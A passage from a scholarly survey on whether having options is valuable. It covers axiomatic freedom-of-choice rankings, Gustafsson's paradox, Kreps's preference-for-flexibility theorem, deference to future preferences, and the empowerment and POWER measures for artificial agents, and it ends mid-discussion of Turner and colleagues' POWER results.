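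- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* All menus with a single option offer the same freedom of choice, because someone with only one option has no real choice.
- *Strict monotonicity.* A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option on its own.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

Together these axioms imply that menus are ranked by their number of options. For any two options $x$ and $y$, the menus $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$ offer equal freedom by the no-choice axiom. By independence, they still offer equal freedom after the same further options are added to both, one at a time. Swapping one option for another therefore makes no difference in a menu of any size. A series of swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, so by transitivity all menus of the same size offer equal freedom.

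The menu $\{x, y\}$ offers more freedom than $\{x\}$ by monotonicity, and by independence this remains true when we add the same options to both. Adding any option therefore increases freedom. A menu of outcomes worth −5, −6 and −7 offers more freedom of choice than a menu of outcomes worth 100 and 99.

The theorem ranks menus, but it does not establish the formula above. The axioms do not imply that a third option adds as much freedom as a second, or that a unit of freedom is worth a particular amount of anything else, so the bonus $b$ is a further assumption.

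### Near-duplicates and worthless options

As van Hees reports, Pattanaik and Xu saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. They thought the counting rule so naive that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected. In their example, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a blue car. The independence axiom implies that the two remain equal when a red car is added to each, so a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. That seems wrong, and they blamed the independence axiom.

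As one repair, Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that this ignores degrees of difference. A blue train and a red bus count as two groups, and so do a blue train and a glass of red wine, though the second pair differs much more. Others have measured how far apart the extremes on a menu are. By that measure, someone who may express only the two most extreme political opinions has as much freedom of speech as someone who may also express many positions in between.

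Van Hees tries weakening independence to take account of distance. If two menus offer equal freedom and the same option is added to both, the menu further from the new option should then offer more freedom. If one menu already offers more freedom, it should continue to do so after the addition, provided the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu. These conditions lead to a contradiction even in simple cases, though they sound reasonable. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and that the distance from a menu to an option is the distance from the nearest item on the menu.

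The menus {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. If the three-week holiday is added to both, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three weeks is two weeks from {1} but only one week from {4}. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest item in each of these menus, so adding it keeps the ranking the same, and {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added first, the same reasoning ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}. Measuring from the furthest item instead of the nearest leads to a similar contradiction. These results rule out only some simple measures of variety, but they suggest that "count the options, allowing for similarity" is harder to make precise than it looks.

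Sen has a more basic objection, which is that the whole approach leaves out preferences. Suppose a buyer who can have one car learns that she could instead have a similar one with a defective gearbox. In a passage that Gustafsson quotes, Sen says she could reasonably judge that her opportunities are no better than before, which contradicts monotonicity. He also rejects the no-choice axiom. Someone who would have chosen to read *Cymbeline* on Sunday loses some freedom if she is ordered to read it, but Sen says it would be absurd to call her just as unfree as if she were ordered to read a film star's reminiscences.

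Once the quality of options matters, the bonus for B in the worked example is in doubt. If any rational person would take the 9, then the 4 and the 3 add nothing, like the car with the bad gearbox, and A wins again by 10 to 9. The bonus seems more plausible if the numbers represent only this agent's preferences, and other people could rationally prefer the outcome she rates at 4 or the one she rates at 3.

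### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson argues against this more careful version of the view. In his main example, a person may be able to buy insurance, skip it or get it for free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy or skip it, but they must all prefer free insurance to both. He then lists five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice has intrinsic value. In these conditions, "better" refers only to the intrinsic value of the freedom of choice on offer, not to how good the situation is overall.

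- *The Value of Rational Diversity.* If a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both is better than having just one. So {buy, skip} is better than {buy}.
- *The Insignificance of Dominated Options.* New options make a menu no better if some item already on it is one that any rational person must prefer to all of them. So {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}.
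- *The Harmlessness of Expansions.* Adding options never makes a menu worse.
- *The Parity of No-Choice Situations.* No single-option menu is better than another. So {free} is no better than {buy}.
- *Transitivity.* If one menu is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

In the insurance case these conditions produce a chain:

$$\{\text{free}\} \sim \{\text{buy, skip, free}\} \succsim \{\text{buy, skip}\} \succ \{\text{buy}\}$$

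Adding options never makes a menu worse, so {free, buy, skip} is at least as good as both {free} and {buy, skip}. It is no better than {free}, because buying and skipping are dominated, so those two menus are equally good. By rational diversity, {buy, skip} is better than {buy}. It follows by transitivity that {free} is better than {buy}, which Parity rules out.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Of the five conditions, he would drop Rational Diversity, because only it implies that some menus of options have more of this value than others. On his view every menu scores zero, which is enough to make the other four conditions true.

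Peter Jones and Robert Sugden published a similar theorem in 1982, with a stronger premise in place of Rational Diversity. They assumed that a menu improves whenever it gains an option that someone could rationally prefer to everything already there. In their example, a prisoner learns that the guards will no longer lock his cell at night but will shoot anyone who leaves. Their premise implies that a choice between staying and getting shot offers better freedom of choice than having getting shot as the only option. A defender of the intrinsic value of options can deny this, since a choice on pain of death is hardly worth having for its own sake. Gustafsson's condition does not apply to the prisoner, because nobody could rationally prefer getting shot.

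### Which condition to give up

The counting rule escapes the paradox by giving up the Insignificance of Dominated Options. The four menus in the chain contain 1, 3, 2 and 1 options, and ranking them by those numbers is consistent. Thomas Hurka has defended this solution. He thinks that agency is an ideal that consists in making a difference to the world, and that someone who chooses one of ten options can be responsible for rejecting the other nine.

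Gustafsson replies with the case of an employee whose boss lets her keep her present salary or choose any lower one. It is hard to see what is good about having the extra options. Yet if the formula for $W$ adds one point for each extra option, fifty lower salaries to choose from would make her job fifty points better.

Gustafsson also gives a more general argument. Suppose a person can choose among three free insurance policies instead of one, and the policies differ only in ways it would be irrational to care about. The two extra policies do not improve her freedom of choice. Now suppose both are replaced with worse options, one with buying insurance and the other with skipping it. Making options worse shouldn't improve her freedom either, so {buy, skip, free} offers no better freedom of choice than {free}. Gustafsson answers the objection that this change adds variety by arguing that the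 free policy already has the attractive features of both buying and skipping, which are safety and no cost.

A defender could instead give up the Harmlessness of Expansions and hold that the value of freedom depends on how many options one could rationally choose. The menus in the chain then score 1, 1, 2 and 1, because once free insurance is available it is the only rational choice. This also avoids the contradiction, but a good new option can now reduce the value of someone's freedom. Suppose each extra rational choice is worth 5 points, and the agent would get 10 points from whichever she prefers of buying and skipping. A menu with both options is then worth 15. If free insurance would be worth 10.1 to her, adding it reduces the total to 10.1, so she should give up as much as 4.9 points to stop the offer. Gustafsson finds it strange that a liberal should think her worse off, all things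 considered, for having another good option.

Sugden accepts something close to this result. In a similar case, he says, the larger menu caters to more preferences but makes the decision trivial, while the smaller one requires a significant decision about one's life. People might well prefer not to face such a decision, but Sugden sees no reason to expect developing valuable faculties to be pleasant. Gustafsson objects that a choice that develops someone's faculties has instrumental value, which is not in dispute. He is right about the development of faculties, but his objection doesn't apply to someone who also values exercising judgement for its own sake. Such a person would still have to accept paying to keep free insurance off the menu.

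Sen's *Cymbeline* example suggests giving up Parity. If being free includes being able to live as one would choose, then {free} is better than {buy} and the chain is not a problem. Gustafsson thinks Sen must be using "freedom" in a wider sense than freedom of choice, since single-option menus offer no choice. He may be right about the word, but that doesn't settle whether the wider freedom is worth having. The problem for the defender is that the wider freedom is hard to separate from ordinary outcome value, because full maximisation already covers the reasons why getting what one would have chosen is good.

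Denying transitivity is less promising. Gustafsson argues that transitivity holds for every comparative, such as "at least as tall as", and that holding the context fixed throughout the proof removes any worry about shifting contexts. A defender could also deny that rationality requires anyone to prefer free insurance, as a follower of Hume might. But then no option would be dominated, and she could not explain why the car with the defective gearbox adds nothing.

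Jones and Sugden explained their theorem by arguing that "the value of freedom of choice" covers two values, which are how well a menu can satisfy many reasonable preferences and how much scope it gives for significant acts of choice. The first value conflicts with Parity, because a menu of free insurance alone satisfies every reasonable preference better than a menu of paid insurance alone. The second conflicts with Harmlessness, because adding free insurance reduces the scope for significant choice. They thought both conditions seem plausible because people have a different value in mind when they consider each one.

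Gustafsson replies that the same inconsistency arises for the overall value of freedom of choice, which takes both components into account. But if one component violates Parity and the other violates Harmlessness, there is no obvious reason for their sum to satisfy both conditions. The paradox shows that someone who believes options have intrinsic value has to say which of these values she means, but it is less clear that she has to give up that belief.

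### When free choice improves the consequences

Options could also matter because they make the consequences better, even if having them has no value in itself. Suikkanen argues this about morally permissible options in *Consequentialist Options*. He is responding to the objection that act-consequentialism leaves people too little freedom because it forbids every act except the best one. He prefers not to rely on the controversial claim that choosing has intrinsic value.

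Drawing on Gerald Dworkin, he describes other ways choice could improve consequences. People enjoy having a choice, and they learn whether they are brave or cowardly by seeing what they do when morality leaves them free to decide. More importantly, choice can be part of a valuable whole. A poem generated at random by a computer would lack something that the same poem would have if a poet had chosen the words to express her thoughts. A gift or a career can gain value in a similar way. These points about permissible options also apply to available ones, since a poet with only one word available at each point would not express much. The cases also avoid Gustafsson's conditions, because the extra value belongs to the poem or the career as someone chose it.

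Suikkanen gives made-up values for what Jill might do after breakfast. Each act has one value if morality requires her to do it, and another if she chooses it from a set of permissible acts that contains it and everything above it in the table. (He leaves room for further acts between visiting her parents and staying in bed.)

| Act | Value if required | Value if freely chosen | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
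| Charity work | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Go to Paris | 150 | 210 | 60 |
| Visit parents | 100 | 215 | 115 |
| Stay in bed | 20 | 240 | 220 |
| Ignore Joe's call | −30 | 100 | 130 |

Traditional act-consequentialism requires the agent to do charity work. On Suikkanen's principle, we go down the list of acts and add each one to the permissible set if choosing it from the enlarged set would be at least as good as choosing the worst act in the previous set from that previous set. Paris is permissible because choosing it has a value of 210, and it only has to match 200. Visiting her parents is permissible because its value is 215, and it only has to match 210. Staying in bed also passes, but ignoring Joe does not, because its value is 100 and it would have to match 240.

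The argument does not show that staying in bed is Jill's best act. If choosing freely from that set added 220 to charity work as well, charity work would be worth 420. But if a rule required charity work for that reason, it would be her only permissible act and would be worth only 200, because the extra 220 exists only if she is free to do something else. Suikkanen points out that act-consequentialism therefore misses an opportunity to make the world better, if free choices are worth that much. If they are worth nothing, his principle gives the same verdicts as act-consequentialism.

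The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Suikkanen admits that he chose the numbers to get the intuitively right answer, and that the increases must grow quickly enough to make up for worse and worse acts. He also says that whatever set of permissible acts seems right to us, some version of consequentialism will produce it. He counts this in favour of his approach, since the debate can then turn to which theory of value is plausible. But this flexibility raises the worry that consequentialism of this kind is compatible with any view about which acts are permissible.

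### Putting the menu into the outcome

The same worry applies to the simplest consequentialist reply to the whole view, which is to count the available options as part of the outcome. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that maximisation, suitably formulated, can accommodate a concern for how a choice comes about. He calls an outcome described together with the process behind it a "comprehensive outcome". In one of his earlier examples, which Gustafsson recounts, two people go without food, one because there is nothing to eat and the other for religious reasons. One could say that they end up with the same thing and differ only in what they could have had, or that one starves and the other fasts, and that these are different outcomes.

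Redescription turns the bonus rule back into maximisation. Let an outcome be a pair $(x, M)$, which means getting $x$ by choosing it from menu $M$, and give it the utility

$$U(x, M) = u(x) + b\,(|M| - 1).$$

With $b = 1$, the 10 in the worked example is still worth 10, because it is the only option on its menu. The 9, the 4 and the 3 are worth 11, 6 and 5, because each is chosen from a menu of three. Backward induction now values A at 10 and B at 11, so it selects B. The best $U(x, M)$ on a menu always equals $W(M)$, so the two rules select the same acts in every tree. They differ only in whether one lists the bonus separately or includes it in the outcomes.

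But one can do the same for any behaviour. For each menu, one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks, described as her pick from that menu, and 0 to everything she leaves. She then maximises utility whatever she does. Sen acknowledges one drawback, which is that the regularities assumed by standard models of rational choice need significant modification. One of them is that an option chosen from a large menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. A polite guest breaks this regularity if she takes the medium slice of cake when a large one is also there, but takes the small slice when only the medium and the small are left. She is still maximising if one of her aims is to avoid taking the biggest slice.

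John Broome has proposed a constraint, individuation by justifiers, that separates the guest from someone who picks at random. Roughly, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Taking a slice when it is the biggest differs from taking the same slice when a bigger one is available, because manners give the guest a reason to care. Fasting differs from starving for a similar reason. An agent who prefers tea to coffee when the menu has an even number of drinks, and coffee to tea when it has an odd number, presumably has no such reason, so her outcomes are just tea and coffee, and her preferences are inconsistent.

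Gustafsson has to reject the corresponding principle for options, which he attributes to Keith Dowding. The principle treats options as a single option if any preference between them would be irrational, but Gustafsson's argument about the three free insurance policies needs such options to be distinct. He suggests that a person can still pick one of the policies even if she has no grounds for choosing it.

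A second constraint is to keep the same utilities from one decision problem to the next. Suppose an agent values a menu at the worth of its best option plus one point for each other option. She then values a menu of options worth 9, 4, 3 and 2 at 12. If she turns it down for a single outcome worth 11.5, she is not maximising $U$, and the hypothesis has failed. Someone could rescue the hypothesis by drawing another distinction between outcomes, so a limit on distinctions is also needed.

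Under Broome's constraint, whether the agent in the worked example should choose A or B depends on whether a rational person could prefer getting the 9 with the 4 and the 3 available to getting the 9 alone. Hurka's view implies that she could, because she would have turned down the 4 and the 3, while Gustafsson's view implies that she could not if those options are dominated. Redescription does not settle this disagreement, but makes it about what is worth caring about rather than whether to maximise. Broome's constraint excludes nothing for a follower of Hume, who thinks that no preference is irrational. They would need something like Hammond's fixed list of things that matter, and would have to argue about whether unused options belong on it.

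## Keeping options open when future preferences are unknown

An agent can have a reason to keep options she will probably never take, even if she sees no value in options as such. She may not know yet what she will want, and having more options protects her if she guesses wrong. The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised this idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In a later discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a decision maker who gives up some satisfaction now in order to "leave open more doors in the future". For instance, a planner might buy equipment that can produce many kinds of goods, although more specialised equipment would be cheaper if he already knew what to produce. Koopmans thought this mattered in practice but was difficult to formalise, and he admitted that his attempt had not got very far.

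Witsenhausen (1974), in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, gives the example of American energy policy, which people judged by different standards in 1973 than in 1953 because they had come to care more about the environment. Planners in 1953 could not have foreseen how far opinion would move, but Witsenhausen thinks they should have allowed for some change. He suspects that planners usually use a procedure he calls "assumed permanence", optimising at each date as if their current preferences would never change again. He thinks a planner who rejects the "optimal" plan for a more flexible one that looks worse today is responding, perhaps intuitively, to the possibility that preferences will change.

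### Steak or fish

Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant today for a dinner several months away. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she will want steak that evening and a 40 per cent chance she will want fish.

| Restaurant serves | If she wants steak (0.6) | If she wants fish (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Fish only | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

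The menu with both dishes is worth 2.4 more than the better of the other two, so flexibility is worth 2.4 to her. All of this comes from the evenings when she wants fish, since 0.4 × (8 − 2) = 2.4.

If she were sure she would want steak, the menu with both dishes would be worth 10, the same as steak alone. She would also have no reason to pay extra to have fish on the menu if she were unsure only how much she would enjoy steak, and would order it anyway.

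### Kreps's theorem

The example starts with tastes and works out how the diner should rank menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts with the ranking of menus and asks when uncertainty about future tastes could explain it. There are finitely many items, and the agent can rank all the menus made up of them. Kreps needs two conditions:

- A larger menu is never worse. If menu $A$ contains everything on menu $B$, then $A$ is at least as good as $B$.
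- If adding $B$ to $A$ brings no gain, then adding $B$ to a larger menu that contains $A$ brings no gain either.

A ranking meets both conditions if and only if there is a finite set $S$ of possible tastes, with a utility $U(x,s)$ for each item $x$ under each taste $s$, such that the agent ranks menus by

$$V(A) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{x \in A} U(x,s).$$

The value of a menu is the sum, over possible future tastes, of the value of its best item under each taste. The sum needs no separate probabilities because one can multiply them into the utilities. With these multiplied in, the diner's steak is worth 6 and the fish 2.4 under the taste for steak, while the steak is worth 0.8 and the fish 3.2 under the taste for fish. The menu with both is worth 6 + 3.2 = 9.2, as before.

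A sum of this kind meets the conditions. Adding items to a menu cannot lower the maximum under any taste. If adding $B$ to $A$ leaves the total unchanged, then nothing in $B$ beats the best item in $A$ under any taste, so nothing in $B$ can beat the best item in a larger menu that contains $A$.

The other direction requires constructing tastes from the ranking. One method uses *closed* menus, which any further item would improve. It gives each closed menu $C$ a taste on which everything outside $C$ is worth some amount $m(C)$ and everything in $C$ is worth nothing. A menu then misses out on $m(C)$ exactly when all its items are in $C$. The method sets these amounts in order, from the best closed menu to the worst, so that menus of equal rank miss out on the same total, and on more than any menu ranked above them. This always works, because any larger closed menu containing $C$ ranks strictly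 higher, so its amount is already set. By the second condition, adding redundant items to a menu doesn't change what it misses out on. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) also gives a simple proof, using Möbius inversion.

For the diner, this method produces one taste under which only steak has value and another under which only fish does. If steak is worth 2 under the first and fish is worth 1 under the second, the steak menu is worth 2, the fish menu 1, and the menu with both 3, which is the right order. But these tastes differ from those in the table, where both dishes always have some value to her.

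### What the inferred tastes are

A ranking can meet Kreps's conditions for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. The bonus rule, which values a menu at its best option plus a point for each extra one, is an example. Every addition improves a menu under this rule, so it meets the second condition trivially. The ranking can even be represented with suitable "tastes": the agent's actual utility function, plus one taste for each option on which that option is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Summing the best score under each taste gives 9 + 3 = 12 for a menu of outcomes worth 9, 4 and 3, and 10 + 1 = 11 for a single outcome worth 10. The agent prefers the menu, as under the bonus rule, yet she may know for certain that she will take the 9. So we cannot tell from her ranking of menus alone whether she values options for their own sake or is insuring herself against uncertainty about her future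 tastes.

The tastes are also far from unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider an agent who simply prefers longer menus. With three dishes, either of these sets of tastes produces her ranking:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
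| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the A tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 with the B tastes. The two sets have no taste in common, because every A taste includes ties between dishes and no B taste does.

Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by letting menus contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers steak or a coin toss between fish and pasta, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between steak and fish. With the A tastes, the new lottery is never better than the best existing item, so the menu's value stays at 5. With the B tastes, the new lottery is the best item under B2, and the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. An observer can tell the A tastes from the B tastes by asking whether the agent wants the extra lottery.

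Dekel and colleagues' main condition is that an agent gains and loses nothing from being able to randomise over items already on the menu. With some technical conditions and the assumption that her later choices will maximise expected utility, the set of her possible future tastes is essentially unique. A person who counted every coin toss as one more valuable option would violate the main condition, so choices among menus of lotteries can distinguish her from someone who wants options only as insurance against uncertain future tastes. Dekel and colleagues do not require a larger menu to be at least as good as a smaller one it contains, so their result also covers agents who sometimes prefer the smaller menu.

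It still doesn't follow that the tastes are psychological states. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the agent thinks through the ways her preferences could turn out or only behaves *as if* she did, while being unable to imagine what might happen to her. The diner's ranking of menus also doesn't determine how probable each taste is. Her ranking and all her numbers for menus stay the same if the two tastes are equally likely, with steak and fish worth 12 and 4.8 under one and 1.6 and 6.4 under the other. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, tries to separate tastes from beliefs by letting the choice of menu depend on outside information. Ahn and Sarver instead combine the choice of menu with later choices from it, which identifies the probabilities if the agent anticipates her tastes correctly. If the diner keeps paying extra to have fish on the menu and then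 always orders steak, she was probably wrong about what she would want.

### Whose preferences the agent satisfies

In one way, caring about options here is clearly consistent with maximising expected value. The diner's problem is an ordinary decision tree in which she books a restaurant, chance determines her taste, and she orders. Backward induction values the restaurant with both dishes at 9.2. That figure already includes the 2.4 that flexibility adds, so a further bonus for flexibility would count it twice. The proof that backward induction finds the best plan assumes fixed utilities, but she can meet this assumption by treating steak when she wants steak and steak when she wants fish as different outcomes, worth 10 and 2.

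But those utilities already reflect a decision to defer to her later self. Suppose she has come to think that eating meat is wrong. She now values fish at 8 and steak at 2, whatever she will want on the night, though she still expects to order steak with probability 0.6 if she can. The restaurant with both dishes is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 to her, and the fish-only restaurant is worth 8. She still maximises expected utility and predicts the same behaviour from herself, but she would now give up as much as 3.6 units of utility to keep steak off the menu.

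Expected utility theory doesn't by itself imply that an agent should keep options open for a future self with different preferences. The agent in Kreps's representation values flexibility because she wants to have whatever she will later prefer, and this substantive commitment needs its own defence.

Deference also requires comparing satisfactions across tastes. Witsenhausen points out that utilities at different times have no common origin or scale. If we double the numbers for the diner's taste for fish, steak alone is worth 7.6, fish alone 8.8 and both 12.4. Having both is still best, as it would be on any positive scale. But if she had to commit to one dish, she should now choose fish, and flexibility is worth 3.6 instead of 2.4. Her own ranking of menus may settle these trade-offs, but then her present self decides how much each later taste counts.

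In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes maximising a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. Giving all the weight to the present self is equivalent to assuming that its preferences are permanent, and giving it all to the later self is complete deference. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers him an irreversible choice to send 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to opt in now, but knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children.

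Pettigrew favours giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which supports opting in. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects with the case of Fernanda, who would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but will want to give it to charity when she retires. By the same argument, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this. That seems right, but it means the averaging formula does little to settle when to defer.

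### When to defer

Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts Parfit's point that future reasons can have authority in present deliberation, but only in some cases. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which might identify those cases. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts.

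Learning is the easiest case. If the diner wants to enjoy her meal, and her appetite on the night is good evidence of what she will enjoy, then her later preference is better informed. Her basic aim has not changed, and the ordinary argument for free information applies. Maturing is harder, because what she cares about may change as well as what she knows. Witsenhausen considers a "hindsight criterion", under which planners try to satisfy the preferences they will have at the end. He thinks this makes sense only if there is a right answer and experience brings people closer to it. He admits that this assumption is optimistic, and that historians would grant at most a slight trend towards wisdom among much larger fluctuations.

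Harman's conditions also exclude some later preferences. She imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while feeling happy with them and glad she took it. In another case, she knows that an expedition would produce misleading evidence of an important discovery, so she would wrongly think it had been worth the trouble. Her future approval is no reason to take the drug or go on the expedition. The same goes for preferences manipulated by someone else. Otherwise a manipulator could justify almost anything by making sure the victim approves afterwards. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, argues that there are limits to justifying a decision made for someone else by saying that they will be glad of it, especially when the decision may change who they become.

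Sometimes an act causes the agent to prefer having done it. Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, and her gladness may be reasonable. But she can expect to be glad if she waits too, so she can't decide by asking which choice she would later be glad of. In Pettigrew's reverse case, Cheragh's literary standards will rise if she writes her novel, so she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. Kreps's formula does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the possible tastes and their weights are the same whichever menu the agent chooses.

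People may also have no settled preferences to defer to. Sugden argues that considered preference fails as a standard of value when people's preferences are unstable or incoherent, and he proposes using considered judgements about opportunity instead. This reason to care about someone's options doesn't depend on predicting what they will want, so it is closer to the view that options matter in themselves.

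If an agent defers only to some of her possible future selves, giving herself an extra option may turn out better or worse by her present standards. Suppose Fernando could add a clause that lets him withdraw from the pension scheme when he retires, and he is sure he would use it. By his present standards, withdrawing would be 10 better than staying in if he had learned that the charities were wasting the money, and 30 worse if he had only become less generous. If these are the only possibilities, the clause is worth having only if he is more than 75 per cent likely to have learned of the waste. He would do better with a clause that let him withdraw only if an independent audit found that the charities were wasting the money, provided the audit was reliable and cheap enough.

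## Rules that rank actions by the range of outcomes they leave open

The diner choosing a restaurant still had to value each dish under each taste they might have to work out what a flexible menu was worth. Some rules drop those values and rank acts only by the range of outcomes still possible afterwards. Others combine that range with a goal, as a bonus or a penalty. Most of these rules come from research on artificial agents, where a designer may want an agent to behave sensibly before anyone has given it a task.

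### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that people have to design and tweak utility functions case by case. They proposed a single function for all agents, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it can later sense. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they described a quantity of this kind as essentially the options "available and visible" to an organism.

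The definition comes from information theory. Suppose an agent in state $s$ picks an action $A$ at random and then finds itself in state $S'$. The entropy $H(S')$ measures uncertainty about the later state in bits, and $H(S' \mid A)$ measures the uncertainty left for someone who knows the action. The difference between them is the mutual information of action and later state. Empowerment is the most it can be, over all ways of randomising among the actions:

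$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \big]$$

In the $n$-step version, which *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* also sets out, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions.

In a deterministic world, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the later state $S'$. Empowerment is then the maximum entropy of $S'$, which the agent achieves by making all $N$ reachable states equally likely. This maximum is $\log_2 N$ bits, so two reachable states give 1 bit, eight give 3 bits, and each doubling of $N$ adds 1 bit.

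Unreliable control lowers the figure. An agent with two buttons that each bring about the intended state 90 per cent of the time has about 0.53 bits. If a die picks one of eight states whatever the agent does, the agent has 0 bits, even though all eight are possible.

Suppose act A leads to a single state worth 10, and act B leaves eight states within reach, the best of them worth 5. A has an empowerment of 0 bits and B has 3, so an agent who maximises empowerment chooses B and gives up 5 units of value. She would do the same if A were worth 10,000, because empowerment doesn't depend on how valuable the states are. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward. In their introduction to the subject, also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death,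 a standard by which A is equivalent to death even though it leads to the most valuable state.

The agent could instead add empowerment to the value of the best state, at a rate of $\beta$ units per bit. B is then worth $5 + 3\beta$, which is more than 10 only if $\beta$ is above 5/3. The title of a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, states a milder rule. If "all else being equal" means that empowerment only breaks ties in expected utility, following the rule never lowers the agent's expected utility. But exact ties are rare, so the rule would seldom affect what she does.

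### Choices that go into the measure

Calculating empowerment requires judgements about which outcomes matter, although the measure seems to avoid them. One is the choice of what the agent senses, because it determines which differences between outcomes count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Suppose the eight states under act B come from two colours of a lamp and four positions of a chair. B scores 3 bits if the sensor detects both, but only 1 bit if it detects just the colour.

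The ranking also depends on how finely the states are divided. An agent that can stop anywhere on a one-metre track can reach infinitely many positions, so a calculation has to include some noise or a limit on precision. If the agent can tell positions apart to the nearest centimetre, the track offers about 100 states, or 6.6 bits. At the nearest millimetre, it offers about 1,000 states, or 10 bits. A panel of 256 buttons with distinct effects offers 8 bits in both cases. The panel therefore ranks higher at the coarser resolution and the track ranks higher at the finer one, although neither has become more or less useful. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* points out that real sensors have limits, but a sensor's precision is a poor guide to how much a difference in position matters to anyone.

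The ranking can also depend on the horizon. Suppose one door opens onto four rooms where the agent would have to stay, and another opens onto a corridor that leads to sixteen such rooms. With a horizon of one step past the door, the first door gives 2 bits and the second gives none. With a horizon of two steps, the first still gives 2 bits, but the second gives 4.

The original $n$-step measure has the agent fix its actions beforehand and counts only the final state, so it leaves out the benefit of learning along the way. Suppose there are two buttons and two lamps, and a coin toss determines which button turns on which lamp. An agent that must pick a button before the toss has 0 bits of control over the lamps, but one that can look at the coin first has 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop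 version, in which each action may depend on everything observed so far. Only this version would credit a landowner for waiting for news before deciding whether to develop her land.

Both versions measure what an agent could do. *Goal Revelation* stresses that the maximising policy is used to score a state and does not predict behaviour. *Active Inference* (2026) uses the term "potential empowerment", and observes that empowerment shrinks once the agent starts choosing actions to optimise an objective. After act B, an agent certain to take the state worth 5 has 3 bits of potential empowerment, but her empowerment is 0 bits once her choice is taken into account, because it leaves only one possible action.

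### POWER and averages over possible goals

A different measure asks how well an agent could do, on average, across the goals it might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the version that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 under the name POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\big]$$

$R$ is a possible reward function, which gives every state a payoff, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state $s$ onward if it were maximising $R$. The expectation averages over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current state's payoff, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

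Suppose the agent can move from $s$ to any one of $k$ states and must then stay there forever. Then $V^*_R(s) - R(s)$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the best of the $k$ rewards. The fraction cancels in the definition of POWER, which is therefore the expected value of the best reward. If the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, POWER is $k/(k+1)$. One reachable state gives 1/2, eight give 8/9 and sixteen give 16/17. Going from eight states to sixteen adds one bit of empowerment but only about 0.05 to POWER.

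The formula has the same form as Kreps's, with possible goals in place of possible tastes, and its ranking depends on how much the agent knows about her goal. If she is certain that the single state under act A is worth 10 and that the best state under B is worth 5, the average covers only one reward function. A then scores 10 and B scores 5, so POWER ranks them the same way as full maximisation. The two methods differ only when the average includes goals that the agent knows she doesn't have.

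Turner and colleagues proved that if one state allows every course of events that another allows, perhaps after relabelling the places involved, then it has at least as much POWER as the other for most ways of assigning rewards to places. They also proved that, under a condition on what else the agent can reach, moving to the state with more options is at least as likely to be optimal as moving to the other.

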